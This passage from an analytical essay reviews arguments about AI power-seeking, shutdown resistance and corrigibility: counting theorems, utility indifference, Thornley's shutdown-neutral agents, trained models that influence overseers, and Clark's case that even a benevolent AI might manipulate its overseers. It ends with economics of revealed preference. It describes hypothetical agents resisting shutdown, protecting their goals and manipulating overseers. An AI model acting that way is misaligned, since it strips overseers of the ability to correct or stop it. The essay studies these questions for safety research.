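The count depends on the agent being able to choose between A, B and C. If chance picked one of them, staying on would be best for only half of all goals. Gallow proves a general version of this in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose values for different possible worlds are drawn independently at random, from distributions that are symmetric about the same mean. For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer one as the other, however much they differ.

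With three or more options, if Sia's desires follow a bell curve, she can be slightly more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain outcome and each of two others is a coin toss between two outcomes that no other option can produce. The certain option is best for about 37 percent of goals, and each coin toss for about 32 percent. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two values, so it is less likely to be very high or very low than the utility of a certain outcome.

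This tilt doesn't clearly favor the behavior that writers on AI risk predict. Gallow points out that if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it. Making herself smarter may also leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what she will choose afterward.

In decisions with several stages, Gallow finds that an agent is also biased toward keeping its present desires and toward choices that allow more choices later. The second bias agrees with Turner and colleagues' results. But he finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, although any of these might keep more choices open in a particular case.

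Gallow also distinguishes between having power and pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. This is the same comparison as the earlier test of whether V(B + g) − V(B) exceeds k. One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks, and therefore k, would be tiny. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires, which the argument was supposed to avoid. This answer is good if the drawback is the agent's dislike of what it would have to do, but weaker if the drawback is time or the risk of failure, since greater ability can reduce those.

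### When no ranking of power predicts the choice

Tarsney also proves that nobody can rank all possible situations by power in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, and each of the others then has a 1/3 chance. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others then has a 1/6 chance. Now consider an agent that is easy to please and another that is hard to please:

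| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other agent wants a better chance at the one good outcome. A prediction requires knowing which kind of agent is more common, and that doesn't follow from the assumption that goals treat all outcomes alike. Turner and colleagues' formula gives every state a number, but only once someone has specified how goals are distributed.

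Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better by its own standard, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as good. So counts of goals are most informative about AI systems that have a good chance of taking over completely. They are much less informative in a world like ours, where nobody can expect such power and pursuing it is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life.

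Tarsney leaves open whether an agent that seeks power for itself would take it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others. Among agents that want different things and won't give way, one agent's power probably does come at least partly from reducing the others', but his theorems don't cover this.

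### Useful power and catastrophic power

The gap between wanting power and causing a catastrophe is the subject of Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal realization: some things, such as resources, would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
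- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue those things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. The argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about such things that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain power. Turner and colleagues' theorems concern shutdown and keeping options open. Thorstad thinks that avoiding shutdown matters mainly at a later stage of the argument, where it explains why people couldn't turn off an AI that was already trying to take power, but not why the AI would try. It also isn't obvious that disempowering people keeps options open, since Gallow notes that it might leave an agent with fewer others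 to interact with.

Thorstad also objects to counting outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways, that the agent can move between but never leave. In the four-outcome case, replacing the shutdown outcome with nine dreams makes 12 outcomes, and staying on is then best for only 3 out of 12 goals, or 1/4. If the count is a good guide to behavior, designers can solve the problem by adding dreams. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, the number of outcomes after an action is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

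A defender could reply that most goals an AI might plausibly have concern the outside world rather than the details of its dreams. That seems reasonable, but it replaces the count with a judgment about which differences agents will care about. The 3/4 in the original example also depends on a judgment that the differences between A, B and C matter.

Thorstad's last objection is that the swapped values may be unlikely. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of swaps that favor crime without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward assignments may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good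 reward function. Thorstad goes further and expects a superintelligent system to learn decent values even from imperfect training. People worried about AI risk dispute that prediction, but his objection holds without it, because we can't predict behavior by counting goals unless we know how likely training is to produce each one.

### Goals that come from training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to answer this by counting only goals that fit an agent's training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents train on levels where a coin always lies at the far end. A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level both fit the agent's behavior in training, and they favor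 different behavior only when someone moves the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or go on to other new states. In their model, it collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly. If there are n such states and the agent is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown. The proof uses swaps like those in the four-outcome case. If a goal favors shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the n states produces a goal that doesn't. The new goal still fits the agent's training because the agent never visited these states in training.

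"Patient enough" here means that the discounted visits to each of the n states add up to more than the single visit to shutdown. Suppose the agent reaches a state one step later than it would have shut down and then stays there. Relative to the visit to shutdown, its discounted visits add up to d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor. At d = 0.9 the sum is 9, so with three such states the theorem guarantees a share of at least 3/4. At d = 0.5 the sum is exactly 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. In the earlier delay example, the share at 0.9 was lower, at 0.675, because shutdown and staying on each gave reward only once.

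The theorem improves on counting all conceivable goals, but it assumes that training is of little help. The agent can't get back to any state it saw in training, and training has taught it nothing about shutdown. If it had experienced shutdown in training, some of the swaps might no longer fit its behavior there, and the proof wouldn't apply. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, because an agent that expected repeated losses would have a reason to shut down. They further assume that training produces a goal at all, and that this goal is a random draw from the compatible set. They list these assumptions and call for research on how likely they are to hold.

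### Turner's later doubts

Turner came to doubt part of the basis of his own theorems. A critic objected online that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner first replied that optimal agents were a useful simplification and that researchers could add realistic details later. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that not listening had been a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with their own utility function, but not about optimal policies for the reward function used in training.

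The critic had also pointed out that training might produce agents that follow rules instead of planning for outcomes. Such agents could score well on almost any reward function without developing an interest in power. In a footnote to a later version of their paper, Turner and colleagues address the underlying assumption that the reward function reasonably describes a trained agent's goals. They explain that this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and false in others.

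### What each route needs

Someone could use coherence arguments to show that advanced AI will act like an optimizer, then use the counting theorems to show what most optimizers do. The combined argument would still need evidence that AI systems will have goals about states of the world, that those goals will be spread fairly evenly over the states, and that the systems will be patient.

| | Coherence arguments | Theorems about optimal policies |
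|---|---|---|
| Assume | The agent avoids pointless losses, and the resources it could lose are worth something to it | The agent pursues a goal about states, goals are spread evenly over states, and some actions leave more options open than others |
| Prove | Some patterns of preference expose an agent to losses, and some policies fit no nontrivial goal about the final state | Most goals favor keeping options open in symmetrical environments, and avoiding shutdown if the agent maximizes average reward |
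| Leave open | What the agent wants, how much of it, and when | Which goals training produces, what agents would give up for power, how much they would seek, and whether they would take it from people |

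## Whether a coherent agent must resist being stopped or changed

The argument that a coherent agent must resist being stopped or changed doesn't involve counting goals. Steve Omohundro made it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. An agent that has been shut down can do nothing more for its goal, or as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent given a new goal will work for that one instead. So an agent that wants its present goal achieved has a reason to prevent both shutdown and a change of goal, even if it places no value on its own survival.

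The argument has three premises:

1. The agent values outcomes that come after the interruption.
2. It expects to affect those outcomes if it keeps running with its present goal.
3. Preventing the interruption costs it less than it expects to lose from the interruption.

Suppose an agent has 100 widgets in store, makes 10 an hour and has 4 hours left. There is a 50 percent chance that its owner will shut it down now, and it can prevent this by giving up 5 widgets. If it does nothing, it has an even chance of losing 40 widgets, an expected loss of 20. An agent that wants as many widgets as possible therefore prevents the shutdown, because it then ends with 135 widgets instead of an average of 120. In general, such an agent prevents a shutdown if

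p × L > k

where p is the chance of shutdown, L is what the agent would lose and k is the cost of prevention. With less than an hour left, or a chance of shutdown below 12.5 percent, the same agent would let its owner decide.

The motive also disappears if the agent wants something slightly different:

| What the agent cares about | Widgets if the owner decides | Widgets if the agent prevents shutdown | Better choice |
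|---|---|---|---|
| As many widgets as possible | 120 on average | 135 | Prevent |
| Having 100 widgets | 100 | 100, after replacing the 5 | Let the owner decide |
| Only the widgets it has now | 100 | 95 | Let the owner decide |
| Widgets, but only comparing runs of equal length | 100 if stopped now, 140 if not | 95 if stopped now, 135 if not | Let the owner decide |

None of the last three agents wastes anything by letting its owner decide. The agent that wants 100 widgets would waste resources by resisting, since it would use up 5 widgets and the materials for 5 more to end up where it started. One of the main proposals for safe shutdown is to build agents like the one in the bottom row, which is the strangest.

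### What a request to stop can change

The maximizer in the example has only one goal, and its owner hasn't told it anything. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that both simplifications matter. An AI system might also care about respecting people's wishes. Survival could then help with one of its goals and hurt another, and we can't tell which matters more without assuming how the agent weighs them.

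Thornstad illustrates this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone but drops it when told to. An agent can likewise prefer running to stopping and still prefer stopping when someone asks. These preferences are consistent if they cover whether the agent did as it was told. Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem on when agents will try to control their own shutdown button rules out such preferences. It assumes that agents don't care whether they tampered with the button, only about what happens afterward.

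A request to stop is also evidence that continuing may do harm. Suppose the owner's request makes the widget maker think there is a 30 percent chance that continuing would produce no usable widgets and do damage it considers as bad as losing 100. Four more hours are then worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2 widgets, so it prefers to stop. For this reason, some researchers want to build agents that are unsure of their own goals. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) objects that such an agent must already have the goal of giving its user what the user wants, which is the hard part of making AI safe. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience without ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He is probably right that the theorem doesn't establish that an agent would be indifferent to such a warning, but designers still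 want a safeguard that works if it is.

### Utility indifference

One such safeguard is utility indifference, proposed by Stuart Armstrong and examined by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015. The designer adds a correction to the agent's utility function so that the agent always values shutdown as much as continuing. For the widget maker, the correction is worth 40 widgets. The widget maker then values both shutdown and continuing at 140 if it lets its owner decide, but gets only 135 if it uses resources to prevent shutdown. Unlike a payment for cooperating, the correction gives the agent nothing it could use and only changes how it scores a shutdown.

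The correction has to vary with the agent's prospects. If the designer fixed it at 40 and the machine sped up to 12 widgets an hour, the agent would prefer to keep running. If the machine slowed to 8 an hour, the agent would prefer shutdown and might try to cause it.

Even a perfect correction has known defects. Thornley and colleagues explain that it makes the agent act as if shutdown were impossible, so the agent has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. It would not repair a frayed wire to the shutdown button if the repair used up one widget. Soares and colleagues wanted more from what they called a corrigible agent, which would let its programmers correct it, avoid deceiving them and tend to repair broken safety measures.

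Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that such an agent will make long-term investments even when it will almost certainly be shut down before it can complete them. Suppose the widget maker can spend 10 widgets now to get 15 in its last hour, and there is a 99 percent chance of shutdown before then. The agent makes the investment even though it loses 9.85 widgets on average.

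### Agents that don't compare long runs with short ones

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness, the condition that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If someone is exactly indifferent between two ice creams, any improvement to one will make them prefer it. But a person may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none after the seller adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they like mint better with chips. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

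Thornley would train agents to have preferences between many pairs of equally long runs, but none between runs of different lengths. He calls this condition "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent. He defines preference by behavior, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

One worry about that definition is that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that an agent's actions in the real world almost never settle when its run ends. Each length has some chance whatever the agent does, and its actions only change the odds. To predict how an agent will treat those odds, he adds a principle about competent choice. Suppose a shop spins a wheel to pick a customer's free ice cream. A sensible customer with no preference among the flavors won't pay the seller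 a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between long and short runs won't use up resources to make a long one more likely, which Thornley calls neutrality.

A neutral widget maker therefore compares its options separately for each length of time it might run. Suppose giving up 5 widgets cuts the chance of immediate shutdown from 50 percent to 1 percent. If the agent is shut down immediately, it has 100 widgets if it kept the 5 and 95 if it gave them up. If it runs for 4 hours, it has 140 or 135. Keeping the 5 widgets is better in both cases, so the agent keeps them.

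A neutral agent can still plan ahead. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can either add $1 to its user's account today, or add nothing today and $3 tomorrow if it is still running. He shows that, under a few more conditions, the agent will add up an option's value across each length of time it might run, ignoring how likely its actions make each length. The first option is worth 1 whether or not the agent is shut down before tomorrow, for a total of 2. The second is worth 0 if it is shut down and 3 if it isn't, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses the second. Designers can set how much each length counts, so the agent needn't act as if shutdown were impossible.

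But ignoring the odds of shutdown can make the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly, with a 1 percent chance of being shut down afterward, or steal $2, with a 99 percent chance. If it isn't shut down, it will earn another $100 whichever it chose. Honest work yields $100 on average and theft yields $3, but theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

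His argument also requires that, for any way of resisting, the agent has some way of allowing shutdown that is better for it at one or more lengths and worse at none. There are exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. It might also treat surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to achieve more in a long run that began with resistance. Thornley expects such cases to be rare or easy to manage, and suggests having several ways to shut an agent down.

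### Whether incomplete preferences invite exploitation

An agent with incomplete preferences seems easy to exploit. Suppose it has mint ice cream with chips, and has no preference between that and pistachio, or between pistachio and plain mint. It may swap the mint with chips for pistachio, and then the pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than what it started with.

Thornley replies that no theorem shows that such an agent must end up like this. The expected-utility theorem assumes completeness, so it can't show that agents need it. The ice cream trades don't force the agent into the loss, because it could refuse either swap without acting against a preference. It can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Having given up the mint with chips, it refuses the plain mint and keeps the pistachio. Gustafsson objects that rational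 preferences shouldn't depend on what an agent did in the past. Thornley thinks it is enough that engineers could build an agent that follows this rule. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions also assume complete preferences, so doubts about completeness weaken the case for those conditions too.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with such gaps in their preferences would still have a reason to close them. Suppose a coin toss will give an agent either plain mint, which it can swap for pistachio with nuts, or plain pistachio, which it can swap for mint with chips. It likes each flavor better with the extras but has no preference between flavors, so after the toss it may not swap. If it commits beforehand to swapping either way, it keeps the same even odds of mint and pistachio but always gets the better version. It then acts in each case as if it preferred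 the flavor it swaps for, so it behaves more like an agent with complete preferences.

Thornley concedes that neutral agents face a similar temptation, which Soares and colleagues called managing the news. In his example, an agent will make $2 before a possible early shutdown, and a coin toss then determines whether it could make another $3 by running to the end. If it could, there is an 80 percent chance of early shutdown. If it couldn't, there is no chance of early shutdown. The agent can commit in advance to reducing the 80 percent chance to 20 percent.

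| | Average earnings if it stops early | Average earnings if it runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | $2 | $2.50 |
| Commitment | $2 | $3.33 |

The commitment raises the average in the last column only because more of the long runs are then lucky. A neutral agent makes the commitment if it is free, even though it would not pay to prevent shutdown once it had seen how the coin landed. This pattern violates independence, so Thornley's agents break two of the four conditions for expected utility. Thornley replies that binding oneself takes resources, and that an agent looking for the way that takes the fewest would probably be easy to notice. If the possible lengths count equally, the commitment in this example is not worth making when it costs more than about 42 cents. So Wentworth and Lorell identify a real incentive, but its strength depends on how many resources an agent needs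 to bind its future self.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run lasts 4 moves unless the agent presses a button that adds 4 more. The agents play many runs in a row, and the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/n) × c/m

Here λ is a number below 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current run, n is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. If λ = 0.9 and there are two possible lengths, an agent that chose the long run both times has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses long again and by 1.11 if it chooses short. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can only vary their length by choosing at random.

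After training, the agents pressed the button about half the time. They scored 0.99 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing the two run lengths equally often, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20. They collected 90 percent of the coin value available in a run of the length they had chosen, compared with 94 percent for the ordinary agents.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to neural networks and to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. On grids they hadn't seen before, the networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality and collected 11 to 18 percent more of the available coins than ordinary agents, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorizing the training grids. In 100 scenarios where the language model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, it did so 47 percent of the time, compared with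 91 percent for a model with ordinary training. The drop is large, but 47 percent is close to chance, and Thornley's theory predicts that a neutral agent would refuse every time. The model may have learned to choose at random without learning neutrality about the odds.

Thorstad objects that neutrality sacrifices too much performance. If pressing the button let an agent collect a thousand coins instead of one, a neutral agent would still press it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss because it compares the agent only with the best possible run of the same length, and they acknowledge that it differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley expects agents to do better in the real world because they will rarely face a clear-cut choice between run lengths, but a neutral agent still won't give up anything to extend a run when its owner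 would want it to.

### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, restates the resistance argument for any goal that requires an agent to keep running with that goal unchanged. Clark calls people's power to stop or redirect the agent a veto. If X is what the agent would achieve without interference, v the chance that people use the veto, and L the average loss when they do, the agent can expect to achieve

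X − v × L

For the widget maker, this is 140 − 0.5 × 40 = 120. A lower v is better for the agent, whatever its goal.

Clark admits that this is nearly true by definition once all the conditions are in place. An override must leave the agent worse off on average, and the agent must see no benefit in correction. Even an agent that is certain of its goal may gain from being stopped if it knows that its machine sometimes jams and that its owner will clear the jams. The claim also excludes goals that an agent can hand over to others, and Thornley's agents, whose preferences are incomplete. It doesn't cover the program that has to buy a train ticket either, because the program loses nothing when its owner cancels. So the loss from an override is independent of the goal only within a limited class of goals and agents.

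Even within that class, lowering v is worthwhile only if the agent gives up less than it gains, and it can never gain more than v × L. If the chance of shutdown is 10 percent instead of 50, the widget maker expects to lose only 4 widgets and won't give up 5 to prevent it. An agent therefore has little reason to resist shutdown if people seldom have cause to stop it.

Clark's more original point is that a benevolent goal may not stop an AI from making its overseers less willing to intervene, even if the goal requires people to flourish and so rules out getting rid of them. Suppose 1,000 people oversee an AI that serves 10 million, and its goal is the sum of everyone's welfare. If manipulation harms only the overseers, it harms one person in 10,000. On Clark's assumptions, that harm deters the AI only if manipulation would recover less than a ten-thousandth of the goal's value. Clark assumes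 without evidence that the largest possible gain equals the whole population's welfare. The result also fails if unaccountable power harms everyone who lives under it, or if the goal treats people's autonomy as a side constraint.

### Changes of goal

Clark counts a change of goal as a loss, just like a shutdown. But unlike a shutdown, a change of goal leaves an agent in place, with a different standard of success. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that this difference undermines the usual argument that rational agents protect their goals.

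Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent can meet this requirement for as long as it has a goal, and once it abandons the goal, the requirement no longer applies to that goal. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that abandoning a goal is never a failure of instrumental rationality. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

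Critics reply that this overlooks how goals work inside an agent. An agent that chooses actions by their expected effect on its present goal will judge a proposal to replace that goal in the same way, and reject it. On this view, the widget maker would reject its owner's offer to turn it into a spoon maker that would make 12 spoons an hour for the remaining 4 hours.

| How the agent scores future output | Keep making widgets | Switch to spoons |
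|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has now | 40 | 0 |
| By the goal it will have then | 40 | 48 |

An agent that judges outcomes by its present goal would give up almost 40 widgets to avoid the change. An agent that judges them by its future goal would welcome it, and would probably look for goals even easier to satisfy. Either agent can make its products without wasting materials, so resource coherence doesn't determine which goal an agent uses to judge outcomes.

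The critics may well be right about the systems people are likely to build, because an agent that planned for whatever it might want later would be hard to direct. Gallow's finding that randomly chosen desires favor desire preservation also supports them. But both replies depend on how an agent evaluates its future, which its design and training determine. An agent might also refuse to change because it believes that what it would do afterward is wrong. Southan accepts that this could be a reason, but points out that it is a moral belief, which the instrumental argument can't rely on.

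Thornley's proposal doesn't directly protect people's ability to change an agent's goals. If the owner switches the widget maker to spoons while it is running, the run still lasts 4 hours. The agent can therefore compare being switched with not being switched, and it prefers the outcome with more widgets. So the owner has to shut it down before retraining it.

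## Consistent consumers and profit-maximizing firms

Economists have studied efficient agents for much longer than AI researchers have, and the agents they study exist in the real world. A shopper who gets the most out of every dollar and a factory that wastes no materials are both close to resource-coherent. If efficiency by itself produced a wish for more and more resources, we should see that wish in how such shoppers and factories behave.

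### Testing a shopper for consistency

Economists can't observe utility, so they infer preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, economists say the shopper has revealed a preference for A over B, meaning that A is at least as good as B by the shopper's own standard. If the shopper also reveals a preference for B over C, economists also count A as revealed preferred to C, and they apply the same rule to longer chains of purchases.

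The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions between purchases. If a chain leads from A to B, then A must have cost at least as much as B when the shopper bought B. Otherwise the shopper passed up something at least as good for less money. Here is a shopper who violates GARP:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
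|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

A trader could exploit this shopper by buying each basket in the week when it costs $8 and selling it to the shopper in the week when it costs $10, for a total profit of $4 on the shopper's $20 of spending. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an index that measures inconsistency as the share of spending that such a money pump could extract.

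Researchers more often use the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. To calculate it, they count a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear, which is 0.8 for this shopper and 1 for a perfectly consistent one. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a score of 0.8 as overspending. Whatever the shopper's tastes are, in at least one week the shopper could have bought something just as good for about 20 percent less.

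Polisson and Quah also prove that, under mild conditions, passing GARP is equivalent to always reaching one's level of satisfaction at the lowest cost. This is very close to the cost condition in the definition of resource coherence, and it depends in the same way on what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone buys one unit each of two foods in a week when both cost $1, and two units of each in a week when both cost $2. Swapping the two baskets would have cut their total spending from $10 to $8. They still pass GARP because it doesn't restrict when people want to eat more, and the expensive week may have been a holiday.

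### Why passing is no evidence of endless appetite

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is exactly the right test for a finite record of purchases. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) sets out his theorem as three equivalent statements:

1. Some locally nonsatiated utility function fits the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. Some continuous, concave utility function that always rises when the consumer gets more of any good fits the purchases.

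The theorem needs local nonsatiation, the textbook assumption that a better basket is always close by. Without it, every record of purchases would count as consistent, because a consumer who is indifferent between all baskets could have bought anything.

The third statement lets an economist describe any shopper whose record passes as someone who wants more of everything, even if the shopper doesn't. Suppose Carla has $1,000 a week and wants exactly 5 apples and 5 loaves. At the prices in the table, she buys that basket in both weeks, pays $15 each time, and has a perfect score. Dan has only $15 a week, and his utility from a apples and b loaves is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. He also buys 5 apples and 5 loaves in both weeks, but with $30 he would buy 10 of each, and he would always want more.

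The test can't distinguish Carla from Dan because it treats the amount a shopper spends as the shopper's whole budget. It counts Carla's budget as $15 and ignores the other $985. If a researcher entered the full $1,000, Carla would fail, because someone who always preferred a little more would have spent more than $15. But her choices would still be consistent, and she would fail only because she had enough. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that a shopper always wants more, and the same is true when researchers give the test to a language model.

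### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

The best-known study of whether consistent people do better in life is *Who Is (More) Rational?* by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014). They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households and asked each of them to divide a budget between two accounts 25 times. Participants knew that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. Points were usually cheaper in one account than in the other. The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove a person's contradictions.

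Choi and colleagues compared the score of the person who managed a household's finances with the household's wealth, excluding pensions. Among 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 percent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. At the median wealth of 93,000 euros, that is nearly 17,000 euros. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that allows anything from about 3 to 33 percent. The estimate changed little when the researchers also adjusted for risk tolerance, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live. But this is a correlation. Managing money might make people more consistent, or some unmeasured trait might improve both.

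Even if consistency makes people richer, it needn't do so by making them want more. Choi and colleagues found that people with a consistency score one standard deviation higher were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law strongly favors. If two households had the same income and the same wants, the one that made better use of the tax rules would end up with more. The experiment couldn't detect whether a person had enough, because the software required participants to use their whole budget. In an earlier experiment that let people leave money behind, most never did, but the sums were probably so small that everyone still had a use for the money.

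A perfect score doesn't require an interest in money. Someone who puts every point in the first account each time never contradicts themselves, though they often buy the more expensive points for no better odds. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 almost always did something like this. Choi and colleagues computed a stricter score that also penalizes such choices, and its average was only 0.733. The stricter score added little to the ordinary score as a predictor of wealth, though this estimate was imprecise too.

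Chen and colleagues cast doubt on whether the score measures a general ability. They analyzed two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China, who also made 22 decisions like those in the Dutch study. The average score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were almost uncorrelated across people. Scores on different tasks within an experiment were moderately correlated. Discounts and seasons affect what people buy in a supermarket, and this noise may hide a real connection. But the result makes it harder to treat 25 decisions on a screen as a measure of how well someone makes decisions across their whole life.

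### What people do with a windfall

A more direct way to study appetite is to see whether people who are given money keep working for more. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. It compared players whose prizes differed in size only by chance, such as those who won one prize each in the same draw. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 percent of the prize, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Someone who won a million kronor, about $140,000, earned about 11,000 kronor less each year, or 5.5 percent of average earnings. Most of the drop came from working fewer hours.

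An agent with diminishing marginal utility behaves this way. An hour of work is as tiring as before, but the money it earns is worth less to the winner, so winners cut their least worthwhile hours first. The drop is small, however. Using a model of lifetime earnings, Cesarini and colleagues estimate that a 20-year-old winner gives up about 17 cents of future earnings for each dollar won, and a 60-year-old about 4 cents. Most winners evidently still had a use for more money, so the study is evidence that wants weaken with wealth but do not run out.

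Later research also finds that people earn less after a windfall. Brülhart, Eyquem and colleagues (2026), in *Inheritance and Labor Supply*, studied 135,150 inheritances and 5,340 lottery wins in the Swiss canton of Bern, worth about three years' earnings on average. Earnings fell at every age, and most among people aged 55 to 64, many of whom retired early. The immediate fall was about half as large after an inheritance as after a lottery win of the same size, probably because heirs often expect the money and adjust beforehand. Dutch lottery winners' earnings also fell gradually. A prize of 100,000 euros lowered earnings by 50 euros in the year of the win and by 1,770 euros three years later, according to a summary from IZA, a German institute for labor economics.

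### Higher wages and shorter hours

A raise has two opposite effects on how much a person wants to work. The person gives up more pay for each hour off, which is a reason to work more, but is also richer, which is a reason to take more free time. If the second effect becomes stronger than the first at high wages, hours rise with pay up to a point and then fall. Economists call this a backward-bending labor supply curve.

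A worker can be insatiable and still behave this way. Suppose a worker has $800 a week from other sources, values a total weekly income of c dollars at −128,000/c, and loses 1 unit of utility for each hour of work. The value of income rises toward zero and never reaches it, so another dollar is always welcome. The best choice at each wage is:

| Hourly wage | Hours worked per week | Total weekly income |
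|---|---|---|
| $7.20 | 22.2 | $960 |
| $20 | 40 | $1,600 |
| $80 | 30 | $3,200 |
| $320 | 17.5 | $6,400 |

At $320 an hour, this worker could earn far more by working 40 hours and would like the money, but prefers the time. V, the value of the worker's budget, always increases with the size of the budget, yet the worker puts less than half as much effort into earning money in the last row as in the second.

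Whether real labor supply bends backward is less clear than textbooks suggest. Historical data fit the idea well. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* reports that hours of work have fallen by a little under half a percent a year in the United States and other countries, which roughly halves them over 150 years. It explains the decline by arguing that growing wealth reduces hours slightly more than higher wages increase them. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, find that adults in poor countries work much more than adults in rich ones. Within most countries, better-paid workers also work fewer hours, but in the richest countries, hours stay flat or rise with the wage. Their paper *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* uses a model to compare the effects of growing wealth and higher taxes, and concludes that wealth is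 the main cause of the lower hours in richer countries.

Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, disagree. They assembled surveys from 160 countries with 97 percent of the world's people and found that income explains only a small part of the differences in working hours. Teenagers work less in rich countries because they are in school, and older people work less because they have pensions. Americans aged 20 to 59 average about 30 hours a week, about the same as in 1900, because women's paid work has grown as men's has shrunk. Gethin and Saez attribute most of the shorter hours in rich countries to labor laws and other public choices. If they are right, working hours partly reflect limits that societies set and are a poor guide to how much any one person wants.

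### The best size for a firm

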